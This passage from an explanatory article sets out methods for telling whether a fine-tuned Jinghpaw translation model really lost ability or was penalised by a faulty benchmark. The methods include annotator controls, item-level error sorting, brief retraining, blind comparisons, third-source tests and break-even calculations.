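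Neither interval accounts for the possibility that an annotator is too strict. A second annotator would help, and so would a control, in which the organisers mix in some careful new translations without telling the annotators which they are. If the annotators reject a third of those as well, part of the low figure reflects their standards. METR used a similar control when it gave software maintainers human-written code to review alongside the models' work. The organisers should also draw the sample at random from the part of the benchmark that produced the scores.

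The kind of error in the reference translations matters as much as the number of errors. Taguchi and colleagues let the annotator give a sentence several labels, and the Jinghpaw annotator marked 22 sentences as mistranslated, 22 as unnatural and 20 as leaving out information. A model that gets the meaning right loses points when the reference is mistranslated or incomplete, and a model that writes as people do loses points when the reference is unnatural.

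Even terrible references show only that the benchmark could have caused the drop. Testing whether they did requires correcting them and scoring both models again. If the gap between the models shrinks sharply or reverses, the bad references caused most of the drop. If both models score higher but the gap remains, lost ability or careless training becomes a more likely cause.

Anyone with the models could try a small version of this test on Jinghpaw now, because the annotator wrote corrected translations as well as labels. With 50 sentences, it would reveal only a large change. For translation into English, the faulty Jinghpaw text is the input rather than the reference, so they would have to rerun both models on the corrected sentences.

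### 3. Read what the model newly gets wrong

A total score can hide changes on individual items. *HyperRepair* (2026) notes that a model can improve on some examples while getting worse on others. A reader who knows both languages should therefore look at the items that only one model got right and sort them by why the other model missed them.

In this invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 items. The original model gets 600 right and the fine-tuned model gets 540.

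| Reason for the miss | Example | Newly lost | Newly won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | The reference leaves out the police | 25 | 2 |
| Convention | "Very hard" where the reference has "really difficult" | 45 | 3 |
| Missing knowledge | No word for "pit stop" | 20 | 10 |
| Real error | A dropped "not" | 10 | 25 |
| Total | | 100 | 40 |

The score fell by 60 items, but 70 of the 100 lost items involved wrong references or conventions. On the items that depended on knowledge or accuracy, the model lost 30 and gained 35, so it improved slightly. Someone who read only the losses would have found 30 real ones and concluded that the model had become worse.

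If most of the losses fall in the first two rows, that would suggest the benchmark is at fault. It would also fit Goodhart's law if the developers had tuned the original model to the benchmark. Losses from missing knowledge suggest that the model has forgotten something. Real errors could come from either forgetting or careless training, and the details can help to show which. For example, stock phrases that appear whenever a speaker pauses point to a fault in the training set-up.

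Translations can't simply be marked right or wrong, so the reader would compare both models' outputs on a random sample of sentences. Picking the sentences whose scores fell furthest would over-represent scores that fell by chance, as well as translations that really got worse. Akeret's sorting of Swiss German transcripts shows what this work involves.

Two readers will sometimes disagree about whether something is a convention or an error. It is also hard to tell from outputs alone whether a model lacks knowledge or still has it but has stopped using it.

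### 4. Retrain briefly on benchmark-style data

A model fine-tuned on thousands of folk tales may translate news badly because it has lost the ability, or because it treats every sentence as part of a story even though it can still recognise news vocabulary. Training it on a few hundred news sentences would be too little to teach that vocabulary again, but might be enough to stop it from translating news like a story. Quick improvement therefore suggests that the model had kept most of its ability.

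**Inoculation by fine-tuning**

The idea of learning from a small amount of training goes back to *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019). They studied challenge sets, which researchers had designed to make models fail. Most of these tested natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One added "and true is true" to the second sentence, which led models to make mistakes even though it didn't change the meaning.

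A failure on a challenge set might reveal a weakness in the model or merely a gap in its training data. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues trained the models on a few examples from the set, then tested them on the rest of it and on the original benchmark.

| Challenge | Effect of the small dose | Original test |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words added, or irrelevant negation | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap in one model | Score held |
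| Spelling errors, or a much longer first sentence | Little or no improvement | Score held |
| Reasoning about numbers | 100 examples closed the whole gap in one model, 750 in another | Score fell substantially |
| A misleading sentence added to a reading passage | 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap in one model | Score fell by 7% |

The added training can have three outcomes. If the model then does well on both tests, its earlier training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself has a weakness. If the original score falls, the two datasets probably conflict, for instance because one contains a shortcut that doesn't work on the other.

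To apply this to the disputed case, a developer reverses the roles. The fine-tuned model already does well on the realistic test, so the dose consists of benchmark-style data:

| Benchmark score | Realistic score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers quickly | Keeps its gain | The model had lost a habit, and a better mix of training data might have avoided the drop |
| Stays low | Keeps its gain | The model has lost an ability, or the benchmark-style data are too faulty to learn from |
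| Recovers | Falls back | The tests reward conflicting conventions, or the new training is overwriting the old |

**When recovery is misleading**

A model's score on a test can recover without the model learning the skill. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about numbers from 50 or 100 examples, so they looked for a shortcut. In 35% of the items, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and in 95% of those the right answer was that it neither followed from the first sentence nor contradicted it. Three simple rules gave the right answer for over 80% of the challenge set.

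In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) followed this up with BERT, a newer language model, which they trained on sentences with numbers between 30 and 49. It did well on other sentences with numbers in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70%, even after 20,000 training examples. The model seems to have memorised particular pairs of numbers rather than learned to compare them.

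Their experiments also showed, on a small scale, that training can improve a model's handling of one task while lowering its benchmark score. Training on 4,000 examples of a grammatical pattern ("baked him a cake" and "baked a cake for him") taught the model to handle it, but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, the general benchmark, by about 2%. Training on numbers lowered it by up to 6.5%, though that took up to 100,000 examples. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for questions about tables, where training on just 100 to 300 examples improved results on altered tables but lowered them on the original tests.

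If a model's benchmark score recovers after retraining, a developer should therefore test the model on benchmark-style items that differ from the retraining data. For Jinghpaw, the developer could retrain on travel articles and then test on articles about politics.

**Training on the test task**

A second problem is that almost any model improves on a benchmark after training on similar material. The original Jinghpaw model might gain as much from a few hundred news sentences as the fine-tuned one, so it must be trained on the same sentences and the two gains compared.

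Training on the test task means preparing a model for the kind of task in a benchmark, without using the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) showed how much this practice can affect scores in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 models released before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

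They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the remaining difference between old and new models was small and no longer statistically significant. The team also created a similar gap by training only some of the older models on practice material, then removed it by training all of them.

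The newer models had largely learned how to answer questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. On two other benchmarks, they had no obvious advantage until the team rewrote the questions in that format. Memorised test items were therefore probably not the main cause of their advantage.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models directly, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. When they first trained every model for each benchmark, agreement rose to about 88%. They still recommend direct testing for models that people will use without further training. *Leaderboard Incentives* supports giving every model the same training before a test. It proves that, under mild conditions, developers competing on such a test would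 settle into a stable state in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

The same comparison works for two versions of one model. If the original and the fine-tuned version score about the same on the benchmark after identical practice, the drop probably came from lost familiarity. If the original keeps its lead, the fine-tuned version has more likely lost an ability. The practice must be enough to make a difference but not so much that it teaches the ability from scratch. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that evening out differences in familiarity generally took a lot of practice. Measuring both versions after several amounts of practice is therefore safer than relying on one amount.

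The choice of practice material can also affect the answer. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several mathematics collections. Its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16% depending on the collection.

One proposed method needs only one example with an answer. The model learns the format from that example, then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, treating its own most common answer as correct. Before this practice, a group of specially trained mathematics models scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than their original version. Afterwards the gap had almost vanished, although models that had learned from a much stronger model kept some advantage. The method would be hard to use for translation, because a model's good translations of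 a sentence rarely match word for word.

**Abilities that only seem lost**

Experiments with known facts show that a model's score can drop steeply while its knowledge stays almost intact. For *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented biographies for 100,000 people and trained a model to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

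To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it once on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was about 96%, even after all the training on new people. The retraining data contained none of the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them. This makes the result persuasive, even though the amount of retraining was large.

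The same logic would apply to Jinghpaw. If the model translates "pit stop" correctly after fine-tuning on news sentences that never mention motorsport, it had already learned the term in earlier training.

Image classifiers can also seem to lose more ability than they do. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024), Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues trained classifiers further on some of the categories they had already learned. In one case, accuracy on the categories missing from the new data fell from 23% to 3%, but the classifier's internal representations of those images had generally become easier to separate by category.

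The classifier now gave too high a score to every category in the new training data. In an invented example, a picture of a bus scores 6 for "bus", 4 for "lorry" and 7 for "dog", because dogs were in the new data and vehicles were not. Adding 2 points to all the missing categories gives "bus" the highest score again. Mai and colleagues found that a correction of this kind restored the lost accuracy without retraining. The result held widely with one standard training algorithm, but with Adam it depended on small steps and other carefully chosen settings.

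Newer work suggests that a model can lose habits and abilities at the same time, but at different speeds. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces part of forgetting to a shift that affects all old facts together. This shift pushes the model towards the kinds of answer in the new data and hides the old facts without erasing them. Changes to individual facts build up more slowly and cause lasting damage.

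They tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. When they trained it on random facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, then recovered as training continued, even though the old facts never reappeared in the training data. Recall never recovered when they trained it on which companies made real products. The kind of product gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift kept helping the model and training didn't undo it. They restored most of the old facts in both cases by removing the strongest single direction of change from each set of weights.

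Folk tales share a style, so by this reasoning more training on folk tales would not remove a shift towards storytelling. But the experiment covered only one model and simple facts, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

The result of a relearning test can also depend on how long the model was fine-tuned. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes relearning as an established way to check whether a model has really forgotten something researchers tried to make it forget. But in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks relearned most suppressed grammar rules much faster than new networks learned them, and this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. A lost habit can thus become a lost ability, and a developer can check when this happens by saving copies of the model during training and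 testing them.

**A version for Jinghpaw**

A Jinghpaw team could ask translators for careful new translations of a few hundred news sentences, then train the original and the fine-tuned model on equal amounts of them. It could also train a second copy of each model on the published FLORES+ translations of the same sentences. If the benchmark score recovers only after training on the published translations, the model is probably copying their mistakes and wording. If it recovers about equally after either, the model is more likely regaining a habit or skill that matters outside the benchmark.

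### 5. Compare outputs blind

Retraining can show why a score fell, but not whether readers would notice the difference. To test that, people who know both languages should compare the two models' translations without knowing which model produced each one. They should see the original sentence but not the reference translation. The organisers should vary which model's translation comes first.

The raters should see sentences from both tests. If they prefer the original model on benchmark sentences, fine-tuning has probably cost the model a real ability. If they prefer the fine-tuned model or see no difference, the benchmark score is misleading. On dialogues and stories, a preference for the fine-tuned model confirms the gain. If the raters see no improvement there, the realistic score may have risen because the model copied habits of wording, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

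A modest number of comparisons can be enough to show which model raters prefer. Suppose raters see 80 pairs, call 20 of them ties and prefer the fine-tuned model in 40 of the other 60. If the models were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur a little over 1% of the time. A split of 33 to 27 would be very weak evidence of a difference.

Raters may be able to tell which model wrote a translation even when the models' names are hidden. For example, they can recognize the fine-tuned Jinghpaw model when a news sentence ends with a storyteller's "da". Raters should therefore judge accuracy and naturalness separately. They should also decide whether each translation is good enough to use, because the better of two translations may still be useless.

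### 6. Test on a third source

The way the benchmark and the realistic test were made may give one model an advantage on either. A third test should have as little connection as possible to the data and people behind both models. For Jinghpaw, it would need at least two kinds of text: stories from other speakers, translated by people who had no part in the original corpus, and news or public notices that Jinghpaw writers wrote in Jinghpaw.

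| New stories | New news and notices | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model better | About equal, or fine-tuned model better | The benchmark is at fault |
| Fine-tuned model better | Original model better | The model has lost something real |
| No clear difference | Original model better | The gain was specific to the old corpus, and the training did damage |
| No clear difference | No clear difference | Both earlier changes came from features of the tests |

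The second row doesn't show whether the loss was avoidable. If a run with smaller steps or some added news does well on both kinds of text, careless training caused the loss.

A surprising pair of scores should count for little until it recurs. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected that training a classifier on sentences written by a language model would raise its MultiNLI score and lower its score on HANS, an outside test of whether a model relies on common shortcuts. The pattern appeared clearly in only one of the six starting models they tried. A developer who had tried only that model might have mistaken the pattern for a general rule.

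### Working out the choice for Jinghpaw

Once a developer knows which losses are real, the choice of model depends on what people will translate. For the smaller Jinghpaw model translating into English, fine-tuning raised the score by 6.00 BLEU points on dialogues and lowered it by 5.89 on FLORES+. The original and fine-tuned models therefore tie when about half of the text resembles FLORES+ and the rest resembles the dialogues. The fine-tuned model is ahead by 2.4 points if 30% of the text resembles FLORES+, and the original is ahead by 2.3 if 70% does.

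The break-even point looks more exact than it is. The table shows the share of FLORES+-like text at which each model trained on all the data loses its advantage over its original, calculated from two different scores for the same translations:

| Model and direction | Break-even by BLEU | Break-even by chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-600M, into English | 50% | 63% |
| NLLB-600M, into Jinghpaw | 59% | 37% |
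| NLLB-1.3B, into English | 39% | 39% |
| NLLB-1.3B, into Jinghpaw | 45% | 31% |

The calculation treats a point on one test as equal to a point on the other, without good reason. BLEU multiplies its parts together, so a 10% rise in every kind of match raises the score by 10%. A 10% rise is 1.7 points on the original model's dialogue score of 17.35, but 1.3 points on its FLORES+ score of 12.77. The dialogue score rose by 35% and the FLORES+ score fell by 46%. If equal ratios count as equal changes, the break-even share falls to about 32%.

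The test sentences also differ in length and quality. A four-word sentence contains one run of four words, while a 21-word sentence contains 18, and a short stock phrase is much easier to match exactly. Faulty text limits how high any model can score. If a perfect translator could score 60 on one test but only 20 on another, a lost point on the second would be a larger share of the achievable score.

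If one FLORES+ point is worth v dialogue points, the break-even share becomes

6.00 / (6.00 + 5.89v)

This gives 67% when v is a half and 34% when v is 2. BLEU scores alone can't show which value is right.

Blind ratings avoid the problem because raters can use the same standard for both kinds of text. Suppose raters find that fine-tuning raises the number of usable translations from 40 to 55 in 100 for dialogue and lowers it from 10 to 6 in 100 for news. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible because the original model was already poor at news. The gain is 15 and the loss is 4, so the fine-tuned model would be the better choice unless news made up more than about 79% of the text. If mistakes in news or health advice do more harm than mistakes in conversation, those losses should count for more, which would lower the threshold.

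The developer should also compare more than two versions. When trained on the dictionary alone, the larger model gained 7.91 BLEU points on dialogues into English and lost 3.05 on FLORES+, so its break-even share is 72%. On an even mix of the two kinds of text, it would average 17.7, compared with 15.3 for the original model and 13.7 for the version trained on all the data. Its lead over the original is much smaller in chrF++, at 36.1 to 35.4. Its dialogue score is also the highest of the eight fine-tuned models that translate into English, so some of that score is probably luck, and the model would need to do well on new dialogues before anyone relied on it.
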